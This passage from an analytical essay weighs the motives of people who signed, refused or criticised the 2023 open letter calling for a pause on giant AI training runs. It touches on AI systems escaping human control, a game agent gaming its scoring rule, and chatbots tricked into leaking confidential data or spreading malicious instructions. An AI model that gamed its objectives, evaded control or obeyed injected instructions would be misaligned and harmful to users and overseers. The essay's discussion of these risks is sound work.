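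He concluded that companies should take sensible precautions before they *deploy* a system that will affect millions or billions of people, and he called this "the real reason behind this request for a moratorium". He brought up the longer-term danger from future systems only after that. Asked by the host about human extinction, he said that it was theoretically possible, and that if the current approach led to superintelligence, nobody would be able to ensure that it was aligned with what people want.

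His "real reason" is therefore a version of the burden-of-proof explanation, which fits oddly with a letter that asked companies to stop training. He told the World Economic Forum that the pause should cover "the development and release" of more powerful models so that regulation could catch up.

In the same interview, Russell was generous about what counted as success. When the host remarked that there had been no pause, Russell said that was "up for debate". He cited China's announcement of rules requiring AI systems to produce true information, which some people read as a ban on language models because no model could reliably comply. He also cited Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. Someone who wanted a pause mainly to give alignment researchers time would have had little reason to count the Chinese rules as a success.

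He was much stricter about AGI. He said companies should not try to build it unless they already had a way to control it and ensure that its effect on society was positive. He compared going ahead without one to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions because nobody had worked out how to build a containment vessel.

He also used nuclear power to argue for early regulation. He said the Chernobyl accident had cut the number of new plants commissioned each year by a factor of about ten, so an industry that resists regulation may destroy itself. But with systems more powerful than today's, he thought society could not risk even one such disaster, "because once you lose control, you don't get it back".

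Russell believed that alignment was unsolved and that current methods would not solve it, but he thought there was a feasible path to a solution and described himself as cautiously optimistic. He thought developers were using the wrong methods, which is less bleak than believing that the problem may be beyond them.

### The parts of the letter their reasons support

Bengio's reasons for signing best support the letter's question about propaganda, its complaint about a race between laboratories, and its objection to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which is close to his worry about concentrated power. He did not mention job losses in his post about it, and his remark about autonomous systems only weakly supports the letter's question about losing control of civilisation.

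His fear of misuse could still justify a halt to training. In his later essay he explained that people could make a seemingly harmless model malicious with the right instructions or a little extra training, at almost no cost. His case for a halt would then be much the same as Mowshowitz's, that governments have little hope of controlling what people do with a model after training.

Russell's reasons best support the complaint that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems, and the principle that developers need well-justified confidence before they build powerful ones. His argument about objectives also supports the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control, which the drafters posed without argument. But his argument applies to future systems. He told the World Economic Forum that he was "not too concerned at the moment about GPT-4 going rogue"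 and that misuse was "very feasible", since an operator could have it write a million personally tailored pieces of disinformation in a morning.

Russell had worries that would remain even if the control problem were solved. He told CNN that language models were too unreliable to replace many workers, but that companies could replace a lot of them once the models became reliable and truthful. He also feared that people who depended on machines for everything would lose the incentive to learn, like the passengers on the robot-run spaceships in the film *Wall-E*. He called this "another form of catastrophe", and it fits the letter's phrase about minds that might "obsolete and replace us". Another worry was that a "Dr. Evil" could build a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

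Both men were also concerned about machines that pass for human. Bengio opened his post by discussing them, and Russell's first proposal to policymakers was to ban AI systems that impersonate people. The letter's closest request is for watermarking and records of where content comes from.

Neither man expected six months to be enough to make advanced AI safe. At the press conference, Bengio said society would not find all the solutions in that time but had to "start somewhere". Russell wanted to give regulators time, and his own remedy for misalignment had "a long way to go".

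## What other signatories said about their motives

Few of the letter's other signatories publicly explained why they signed. The fullest evidence of their motives comes from Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students who wrote to early signatories that spring to ask their reasons.

The researchers emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, since those emails were sure to arrive. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They interviewed 21 of the contributors, and the others filled in one of two online forms. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

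This is a small sample of people who chose to reply, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, and it has more people from MIT than a random sample would. The Future of Life Institute had personally invited many of the earliest signatories because of their expertise, so their answers are weak evidence of why tens of thousands of others signed after the letter made headlines. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed. One interviewee, Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice-president, had not signed the letter. He spoke about his regret that government agencies might have used his team's facial recognition software to harm citizens, which is not evidence of why anybody signed.

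Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, about a month after the letter came out. By then critics had spent weeks mocking it as science fiction, and no company had paused, so some signatories may have played down a fear of extinction or forgotten that they had once hoped for a pause. Struckman and Kupiec let interviewees approve the text about them, which protects against misquotation but not against shaded or misremembered answers. They also describe how common each motive was with words such as "few" and "many", without counts.

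### What they hoped to achieve by signing

Almost nobody in the sample signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research and development firm, doubted that any signatory really expected one. Some still thought a pause would be good. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought it would be wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe, and the software developer Simon Mendelsohn thought slower development would give humanity more time to prepare.

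Other signatories rejected much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director of an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory in South Africa, expressed a view more common in the sample. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he had signed because on average it matched what he believed.

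Some signatories wanted to help cautious people inside the companies. Reiner thought the letter made it easier for companies to justify being careful. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said the companies had no interest in destroying the world but did not trust each other to stop. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI, also blamed competition rather than the developers. Perilli was scornful of the hope that the letter would help cautious people in the companies. He thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence would not let a group of ethicists get in their way.

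Other signatories wanted to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Alessandro Saffiotti, a Swedish AI professor, wanted politicians as well as the public to hear about the dangers of uncontrolled development. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at a British business school, expected less from governments. He said that they generally understand technology only as a source of tax revenue, and that technology companies outsmart them even on tax.

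Nearly everyone also hoped to change public opinion. Baeza-Yates signed a letter he disagreed with because he expected its famous signatories to attract attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Who said this seems to have mattered more to him than the arguments they gave.

In this respect the signatories got some of what they wanted. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported six months later that the debate had deepened public unease and made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. It is hard to know how much of that the letter caused, since millions of people were also trying ChatGPT.

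The signatures of people who signed to get attention are poor evidence about the reasons in the text or the choice of six months. Their answers also make it more believable that Tegmark never expected an immediate pause, as he later claimed, since some of the people his institute had invited said in April that they had not expected one either.

### What they were afraid of

Every signatory who replied thought companies were developing AI too fast, but they agreed much less about what that speed might lead to.

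Struckman and Kupiec write that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, a phrase from an anonymous respondent. Their sentence is awkward and could mean only that the people who did envision it were not a large majority, but they also write that just "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk. MIT News quotes Will Knight, who covered the study for Wired, as concluding that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity".

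Vardi's motives were very different from James Koppel's. Vardi said that doomsday "is not upon us" and declined to say whether it was coming. He was worried about harms already under way. In his view, recommendation algorithms chose whatever made the most money and left people seeing different realities. He expected fraudulent emails to soon become more numerous and harder to spot. Automation had already left part of the working class without jobs, and he expected it to reach white-collar work next.

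Koppel, who had done research on programming tools at MIT and founded a business training software engineers, was extremely worried about existential risk. He thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that if powerful AI has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, people should not pursue it.

This argument requires Koppel to believe only that nobody can rule out alignment failure with enough confidence, not that failure is likely. Someone who thinks researchers have a 99% chance of solving alignment in time could accept it. So even the signatory in the study who most clearly feared extinction gave a reason that depends heavily on how much risk developers may impose on everyone else. Damian made a similar argument on Aaronson's blog.

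Vardi and Koppel could sign the same letter because each wanted the public to worry more about AI. Koppel said he would do a lot to convince even one more person to take the risks seriously. He thought the drafters had sought some common ground to win as many supporters as possible. Mowshowitz suspected the same, though Koppel said it approvingly.

Most of the other worries Struckman and Kupiec collected concern broader harms. Most interviewees brought up job displacement. Perilli, who had until recently worked on one of the world's largest automation projects at the software company Red Hat, said he had never before felt that technology put jobs at serious risk. Rosman doubted that workers could retrain quickly enough. He feared that very high unemployment would leave many people with no stake in society's success, and that this could end in violence.

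Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), worried that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics. He also pointed out that respectable journalists retract their errors, and wondered how chatbots could be made to do the same. Kuipers worried about trust more generally. He said that people depend on being able to assume that products work, and that society could suffer huge damage if companies undermine that trust.

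Some signatories also raised smaller, more personal harms. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, objected to products that present ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches and a chatbot might hurt their feelings or affect their relationships without anyone intending it. Perilli did not want the whole world to use an AI that reflected the outlook of one small group of culturally similar developers.

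A halt to training is a poor remedy for most of these harms, for the reasons that critics of the letter gave. But two of the harms signatories raised happen partly while a company is building a model. One is the treatment of the people who label data and moderate content for AI systems, often in low-wage countries. Winfield was especially angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, who look at traumatic material for hours a day and, he said, get no psychological support. The other is the use of energy and water. Winfield thought it absurd to pursue ever more complex and inefficient AI during a climate emergency. A pause in training would reduce both harms somewhat, though companies also use energy and employ moderators after release. But very few signatories mentioned the environment, so environmental concern can't explain much of the support for the letter.

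Some interviewees combined everyday worries with a fear closer to loss of control. Rosman talked mostly about fraud, toxic substances and unemployment. But he also said that developers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, and that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Carlsmith makes a very similar argument about trial and error. But Rosman did not say what the failure would be, and his remark would apply as well to an engineered pathogen as to a misaligned machine.

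### "The root of the problem"

Few of the signatories shared the letter's existential fears, but Struckman and Kupiec trace nearly every interviewee's fears to interpretability and alignment, which they discuss under the heading "The Root of the Problem".

Their argument is roughly that developers can see what goes into a model and what comes out, but have little idea how the model gets from one to the other. This makes it hard for developers to specify exactly what they want the model to do. Such a model may do something unexpected, and the consequences get worse as people give it more influence over the world. Companies in a race release it anyway, which leads to the harms that signatories described.

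The interviews strongly support the claim about opacity. Rojas said that nobody has any idea what the models are doing. Barry Bentley, a lecturer in Cardiff, complained that people cannot scrutinise a black box's internal reasoning. Arvind Tiwary, the founder of a technology business, said that engineers build today's systems by trial and error, with no theory. Saffiotti thought it extremely dangerous to build systems too complex to understand and control, then use them in ways that directly affect people's lives.

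The step from opacity to alignment is less well supported. Barto, who had written about the problem in his textbook on reinforcement learning, is the only interviewee quoted on it at any length. He credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the point that people may ask a machine for something other than what they really want. The machine then finds whatever best satisfies the objective it was given, and nobody knows beforehand what that will be.

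This is plainly an alignment problem. Struckman and Kupiec claim that such failures come from opacity, but their example, a racing game much like CoastRunners, doesn't fit that claim. Barto's point would also apply to a completely transparent system if the people who set its objective had made a mistake.

Barto also did not claim that alignment was beyond any known method. He called the gap between what we ask for and what we want "a problem", and he thought research into explainable AI was really important. He wanted strong regulation of industry but said it should not inhibit research, which would be an odd exemption to ask for if he feared that the research itself could end in loss of control.

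Joe Kwon, another signatory, studies how to make models behave as expected in situations that are new to them, which is part of alignment as most people define it. Struckman and Kupiec describe this as research on an *immediate* problem and present his priorities as wildly different from Koppel's. Kwon told them he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. Evidently, people can care about alignment, and even work on it, because today's models are unreliable.

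Most of the support for "alignment" in the study comes from signatories who thought that developers did not understand their models. Several thought that models might therefore do things nobody wanted. Struckman and Kupiec explain that interpretability and alignment drive arguments about existential risk, and Koppel and a few others took such arguments seriously, but this does not show that the rest of the sample accepted them.

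The same heading also covers what Winfield called "just bad engineering". He asked what would happen if railway companies adopted Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Barto said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge does not simply build one and let the public try it. Neither remark depends on the AI having goals. Both men were saying that developers should know a product is sound before people rely on it, so their comparisons support the burden of proof explanation more directly than alignment difficulty. The comparisons also apply most naturally to release, since a bridge does not endanger the public while it is still being designed.

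A single root probably couldn't explain so many different worries. Even if developers understood every detail of a model, companies could still use it to replace workers, a few firms could still collect most of the profits, and somebody would still have to label the data. Struckman and Kupiec say that the categories are their own, so the "root" is their interpretation of the interviews, not something they asked signatories to vote on. The signatories clearly shared the belief that companies were moving too fast with products they didn't understand.

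### Limits on research or limits on release

None of the signatories in the study thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market. But when Struckman and Kupiec asked what should happen next, several described limits quite different from the letter's six-month pause.

| Signatory | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| James Koppel | No development of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Moshe Vardi | Possibly rules as strict as those for nuclear and biological weapons |
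| Phillip Isola | Development mainly in a research setting, if that is possible; he also raised weapons-style rules |
| Andrew Barto | Strong regulation of industry that leaves research free |
| Benjamin Rosman | Oversight and less public access to very large models, and perhaps a size limit for models trained on certain subjects |
| Alessandro Perilli | Outside scrutiny of data and training, while OpenAI and other companies carry on |

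Koppel came closest to supporting a halt in training, and he wanted it to last much longer than six months. Isola, Barto and Rosman were more comfortable with research than with products, which is almost the reverse of the letter's position. Perilli said he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

Vardi was one of three people who mentioned regulating advanced AI like weapons of mass destruction, though his chief concerns, fraud and polarisation, might suggest consumer protection instead. Struckman and Kupiec note that the three held this idea with varying certainty, but don't say how firmly Vardi held it. Perhaps he thought the present harms were serious enough to justify it. Isola's reason is clearer, because he was most worried about people using AI as they intended, with countries adapting these models for war and starting an arms race. He had supported open-source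 technology all his life, but now felt deeply uncomfortable about whether developers should publish models like these.

### Gary Marcus and the present risks

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of large language models, is the best-documented case of someone who signed in spite of the letter's arguments. When the letter appeared, he wrote that there were things in it to fuss over, such as its vague threshold. But he supported its spirit, which he took to be a call for caution until people better understood the risks and benefits.

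Within days of the letter, Marcus wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that he considered language models unreliable and nowhere near artificial general intelligence, but that they could "rip apart our social fabric". He blamed the combination of unreliable technology, extremely fast deployment, irresponsible companies and a lack of regulation. He added that many signatories were worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. He gave no count, but the MIT interviews suggest he was right about the experts who signed early.

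Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) reported on 5 April that Marcus had signed because he was concerned about misinformation, and that he expected digital manipulation to make the 2024 US election a "train wreck". In a separate post, Marcus said the "real reason" he had signed was that it was time for people to speak up in a coordinated way. He had not thought the moratorium had any realistic chance. The two accounts are compatible, since he feared misinformation and hoped his signature would add to coordinated pressure.

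Marcus signed even though he thought the letter exaggerated how close artificial general intelligence was, and wrote that he "held [his] nose" on that point. A month earlier, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, had proposed a moratorium of their own, which would stop large-scale deployment but not research until governments had set up rules like those for medicines. Companies would release a system in stages and have to make a case for its safety.

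He preferred his own proposal, but by the time he saw the institute's letter, the text was final and about 30 significant people had already signed. He noticed Bengio and Wozniak among them, and decided that a coalition mattered more than a better text. He had had a heated public debate with Bengio in 2019, and liked the idea of signing alongside people he often disagreed with.

Marcus was frightened by a change in the companies' behavior. A year earlier, he had rated his worry at six out of ten, when Google was holding back a chatbot it considered unready and Microsoft seemed to have learned from past mistakes. Then ChatGPT became popular. Microsoft's chief executive talked about making Google dance, and the company kept Sydney running after its conversation with Kevin Roose, with fixes Marcus considered feeble. His worry rose to nine. Unlike Russell, who focused on the possibility that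 the chatbot might have a goal, Marcus focused on the company's willingness to keep a product on the market after an alarming public failure.

Marcus wanted developers to work on alignment in the sense of making present models work properly. He singled out the letter's list of qualities that developers should give today's systems, which includes "aligned", and said no sane person should have opposed it. He described current models as powerful, reckless and difficult to control, like bulls in a china shop, which implies damage without intent. He would have wanted them to work properly even if he were certain that nobody would ever build a superintelligence.

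### Signatories who feared extinction

The jobs of other signatories are a poor guide to their motives. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent names includes the heads of Getty Images and of Stability AI, which makes image generators, as well as three researchers from DeepMind, but it doesn't give their reasons for signing. In the MIT study, Koppel feared extinction, though he worked on the quality of ordinary software. Steve Petersen, a philosopher, studies superintelligence and value alignment, but the remarks Struckman and Kupiec report from him are about fusion energy, cures for cancer, and programmers who work so hard on their tools that they don't stop to consider how to use them.

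Connor Leahy was the chief executive of Conjecture, a company that says it works on making AI systems "boundable, predictable and safe". In the week the letter came out, he told Fox News that the risk was human extinction. He said that nobody understands these systems, that larger ones will be more powerful and harder to control, and that developers should stop the larger experiments and work on reliable, bounded systems instead.

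This explains why the limit should apply to models bigger than GPT-4, which Marcus's fears do not. If systems become harder to control as they grow, the next one is more dangerous than any product already on sale. Leahy also argued against waiting for clearer evidence, saying that there are only two times to react to an exponential, "too early or too late", and that existentially dangerous systems were not too far away.

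He didn't explain in these remarks why control should get harder with size, which would need an argument like Carlsmith's. He relied mainly on what the developers themselves had said. He quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and said early in 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". The letter's drafters had cited a much milder remark by Altman.

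Readers of the Fox News article could easily have missed how much Leahy's reason differed from the others. A few paragraphs after quoting him on extinction, the reporter wrote that the main argument for a pause was that it would give companies and policymakers time to develop safeguards, so that research could continue without disinformation upending people's lives.

Nate Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, also signed. He thought the leading laboratories should stop trying to make AI more capable until people had had time to come up with a plan that would probably work. He believed that a single laboratory could do some good by stopping even if the others carried on, so he relied less than most of the letter's supporters on an agreement between rivals. On this view, six months could only be a beginning, because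 the pause should last until there is a good plan.

Some signatories were convinced by several of these arguments at once. One was Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who worked at Google but was giving his personal opinion. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023) wrote that some supporters of a pause think misaligned AI will destroy humanity, some worry more about problems such as mass unemployment, and others fear what malicious people will do with powerful AI. He agreed with all of them to some extent. He doubted that doom was guaranteed, but thought the possibility alone was a good reason to adopt the letter's measures. He thought the social and economic problems, taken together, were also a sufficient reason to slow down, because AI might improve faster than people can learn new skills and because defending against new kinds of fraud, hacking and warfare would take time.

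It makes little sense to ask which worry was the real reason for someone like O'Callahan, who found each one sufficient reason to slow down. If researchers had solved alignment in March 2023, he would still have had the other reason. But he would not have signed for just any reason. He wasn't a fan of the institute or of Musk, he wasn't confident that the pause would happen, and he thought the joke about giving academics time to publish their papers was beneath Aaronson.

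He also considered what he saw as the two strongest objections. One was that China might overtake the West during a pause. He thought this very unlikely because Western-aligned countries led in training large models, controlled the manufacture of the best chips and had most of the best researchers. He also thought China's government disliked social disruption and would probably be careful. The other objection was that capabilities might jump suddenly after a pause. He thought this was unlikely to outweigh the benefits even if it happened.

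Josh Cogliati, another signatory, replied to O'Callahan's post with a different view of what alignment could achieve. He saw no hope of people controlling superintelligent AI, but some chance that it might be ethical. He wrote that ChatGPT already understood human ethics much better than any program he could write, but he worried that a being can know what is good and still not do it.

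## Why some people refused to sign or objected to being cited

O'Callahan signed because he accepted nearly every argument for slowing down. Many people who refused to sign also wanted AI companies to behave differently, but some thought the letter greatly understated the danger, and others thought it focused on the wrong one.

### People who feared misaligned AI and did not sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. He refused to sign because he thought the letter understated how serious the situation was and asked for too little to solve it. He wanted all scaling shut down until somebody solved alignment, the position Aaronson had found consistent but did not share.

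Yudkowsky also objected to the letter's focus on "human-competitive" intelligence, because he thought the key issue was what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans. He thought the important thresholds might not be obvious, that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. If he is right, the letter's limit is rather arbitrary, because nobody knows whether GPT-4 is near the largest safe size, and six months of writing protocols probably wouldn't reveal that size.

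Nate Soares signed, although he wanted laboratories to stop until there was a plan that would probably work. Yudkowsky had a similar view of what should happen, so the two may have differed mainly over what a signature means. A person can reasonably sign a weak request as a first step, or refuse because signing would suggest that the request is enough.

A commenter on an AI safety forum refused to sign for a different reason, thinking the pause might bring dangerous AI closer. The commenter expected very dangerous AGI to arrive eventually and thought people were extremely unready for it but making slow, steady progress, so it would be much better for AGI to come later. But the commenter thought that progress towards AGI depended mostly on research at the time, and would depend on scaling up known techniques only in the future. If laboratories couldn't use more computation or data, they would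 put more effort into getting better results from what they were allowed, and could then apply their discoveries to much larger training runs once the pause ended.

Whether the commenter's objection holds depends on how much of AI's progress in 2023 came from larger training runs rather than new ideas. The commenter admitted it was hard to be very confident about this.

The commenter agreed that a pause might be good practice, send a message or reduce investment, and didn't judge anyone for signing. But the commenter was more enthusiastic about talking to AI researchers, who might then help with alignment, or at least stop publishing work that brings AGI closer. The commenter also expected that if an AI escaped control and killed everyone, nobody would have deliberately released it. The commenter thought the letter intervened too late in a model's development, while critics who wanted limits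 on deployment thought it intervened too early.

Another forum user would have signed a narrower letter that argued only for the pause. The user often trusted tech leaders' judgement more than elected officials', and feared that governments would misuse vague new powers.

Someone else worried that the pause would shrink OpenAI's lead. A company well ahead of its rivals can slow down later if its systems start to look dangerous, while companies that are level with one another may not dare to. Because the limit was set at GPT-4, OpenAI was arguably the only company that would have to stop advancing, and the others could use the six months to catch up. This is a serious problem for the institute's claim that a joint pause would relieve the pressure on everyone. But the objection holds only if OpenAI had a clear lead, and another user doubted that it was ahead of Anthropic.

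### The harms Kapoor and Narayanan would substitute

On the day Yudkowsky's article appeared, Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the opposite complaint, that the drafters were distracted by science fiction. In their AI Snake Oil blog post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety are three of the main risks of AI. But they argued that in each case the drafters had presented a speculative risk and ignored a version of the problem that was already harming people.

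They thought the letter should have warned about careless use of AI instead of propaganda. They argued that disinformation is easy to produce but hard to distribute, and that they had seen no prominent disinformation campaigns using existing capable open-source models. They were more worried about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Language models generate text that is plausible but not necessarily true, and people use them where accuracy matters. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles, and later found errors in 41 of them.

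This is a useful correction, but the drafters had asked about "propaganda and untruth", which includes CNET's errors. The substituted harm is also closer to an alignment problem than the original one, since CNET presumably wanted accurate articles.

Kapoor and Narayanan would replace the letter's concern about the loss of all jobs with concern about exploitation and a shift of power from workers to companies. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without credit or payment, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, as a way to treat artists fairly. They also thought the letter's drafters had accepted OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 too readily. The model had done well in exams for lawyers and doctors, but they argued that tests designed for humans reveal little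 about how useful a model is in practice. They called the result "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that exaggerates its power and so helps the companies selling it.

They would replace the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control with concerns about security flaws. Users had already tricked nearly every released chatbot into leaking confidential details. Even with the models on sale in 2023, an attacker might make an AI assistant reveal its owner's personal data or shut down other systems, and malicious instructions might spread across the internet from one assistant to another.

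This is the least convincing of their substitutions. Misinformation from careless use is still a misinformation problem, but a chatbot that leaks data is a different problem from machines replacing humanity, and fixing the first would not fix the second. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people do need to think about AI's long-term effects, but that existential worries have taken attention and resources from more pressing risks. They don't argue that advanced AI is impossible or that researchers can align it. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the letter's more distant fears "valid long-term concerns", but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

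They also argued that a pause was the wrong remedy because it treated AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which governments can try to contain. Language models cost far less to build, and many people know how to build them. A version of Meta's LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. They thought new abilities and risks would now come mainly from the thousands of applications that use these models, rather than from larger models. They preferred product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

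Mowshowitz also considered LLaMA nearly impossible to control, but he concluded that governments should intervene before training, while they still could. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that governments should regulate applications instead. Their laptop example shows that a pause would have little effect on the harms they cared about most. It doesn't quite show that a pause would fail, because training a model more powerful than GPT-4 still required resources that very few companies had.

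Their disagreement with the institute later became more explicit. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they challenge the idea that AI is an existential threat and view it as a "normal" technology, like electricity. They object to both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI like a separate species. On this view, the letter's phrase "nonhuman minds" is both a distraction and a mistake about what AI is.

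### The researchers whose work the letter cites

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the first work in the letter's alphabetical reference list, asks in its subtitle whether language models can be too big. Its authors might seem likely to support a campaign against bigger models. Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Timnit Gebru, a co-author who was helping to lead the company's AI ethics work.

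On 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" the letter had cited, published a statement through the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had already proposed. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and they linked the focus on hypothetical risks to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

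They wrote that the drafters had addressed none of the ongoing harms, and named these:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few.
- Synthetic media reproduces systems of oppression and damages the information people rely on.
- Power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

The statement's word "none" is too strong. The letter called for ways to identify synthetic media, as the statement acknowledges, and objected to leaving decisions to unelected tech leaders. But the letter did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

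The objection most relevant to alignment is about who is to blame for harm. The Stochastic Parrots statement argues that phrases like "powerful digital minds" make people trust chatbots too much and attribute agency to the machine. It says accountability belongs to the people who build these systems. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, calling it misaligned can make the harm sound like the chatbot's doing, even though a company decided to release it.

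This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that alignment is a false problem. The boat that went round in circles had no mind to blame, and its designers were responsible for its scoring rule, yet it still did something they had not intended. A court could hold a company fully liable for a system it did not know how to control.

They did not ask for a longer pause or a shorter one. They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products generate. They agreed that tech leaders should not decide alone, but did not trust academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, content moderators with post-traumatic stress, and artists whose work companies had taken. They also rejected the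 idea that society must adapt to AI, as if the only choice were how fast to go. (In a footnote, they pointed out that the drafters had listed eugenics among "potentially catastrophic" technologies, although it had already done real harm.)

Reuters reported that day that four experts had expressed concern about the letter after it cited their work. Three of them, Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written *Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell said that the drafters had treated questionable ideas as given, in a way that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

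The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had a different objection because her paper with Bucknall *is* about existential risk. She told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make such risks worse. She also thought other important risks weren't getting the same "Hollywood-level attention", and that it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter warning of propaganda. Civil society groups had documented a rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it, and Twitter's plan to charge for research data was already affecting her laboratory's work on misinformation.

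Tegmark defended the citations by saying that citing people only means they endorse a particular sentence. That defence is weak here because the sentence is about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, put that phrase in quotation marks in their response to the letter and called the risks hypothetical. Dori-Hacohen argued that the danger does not depend on AI having that level of intelligence. The drafters could have avoided both complaints by writing that AI systems can pose profound risks, without saying how intelligent those systems are.

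Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited but stood by the letter, telling Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. His paper is one of the eight cited works mainly about advanced AI. The four objectors wrote two of the cited works outside that group, so their disagreement with Hendrycks roughly follows the division among the cited works.

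### Whether the organisers answered the charge

Critics often said that the letter diverted attention from present harms. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that the focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She worried about companies like Google and Microsoft dominating the market, about creative workers' jobs, and about exaggerated claims for AI products.

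The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that present harms and the dangers of advanced AI are "not mutually exclusive challenges". Tegmark likewise told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

This is true, and together with the institute's record of supporting regulation, it is a good answer to the charge that the organisers don't care about present harms. That record even covers exaggerated claims for AI products, one of Myers West's concerns. But the critics mainly claimed that dramatic risks take up too much of people's limited attention, and two real problems can still compete for legislators' time.

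Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide some evidence on public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, using real news headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times. Some participants read five items about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none.

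Reading about existential risks made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but there was no consistent evidence that they worried less about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

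The experiments count against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or misinformation. But they measured people's opinions just after a short reading. Kapoor and Narayanan were more concerned about resources, policy debates and the secrecy of AI companies, which the experiments did not measure.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered a broader version of the charge, which includes the claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment and hype. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that this talk caused it. They thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They added that more investment could also support work on present problems.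 This is a fair reply to the claim about money, but it doesn't settle whether lawmakers neglected anything.

The institute's reply that both kinds of harm matter is weakest where the remedies conflict. Someone who fears stolen or misused models may want companies to keep the details secret. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that OpenAI had used the fear of disinformation to justify revealing so little about GPT-4. They expected the letter to encourage more secrecy, which would make it harder for academics to find security flaws. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, wanted companies to disclose their data and designs. Compromises are possible, such as giving auditors access without publishing the model, but the institute's reply doesn't help anyone choose between secrecy and disclosure.

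The FAQ also does little to answer the charge of hype. The staff repeated that AI was already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks, which is the claim critics were disputing.

### Why the objections point in opposite directions

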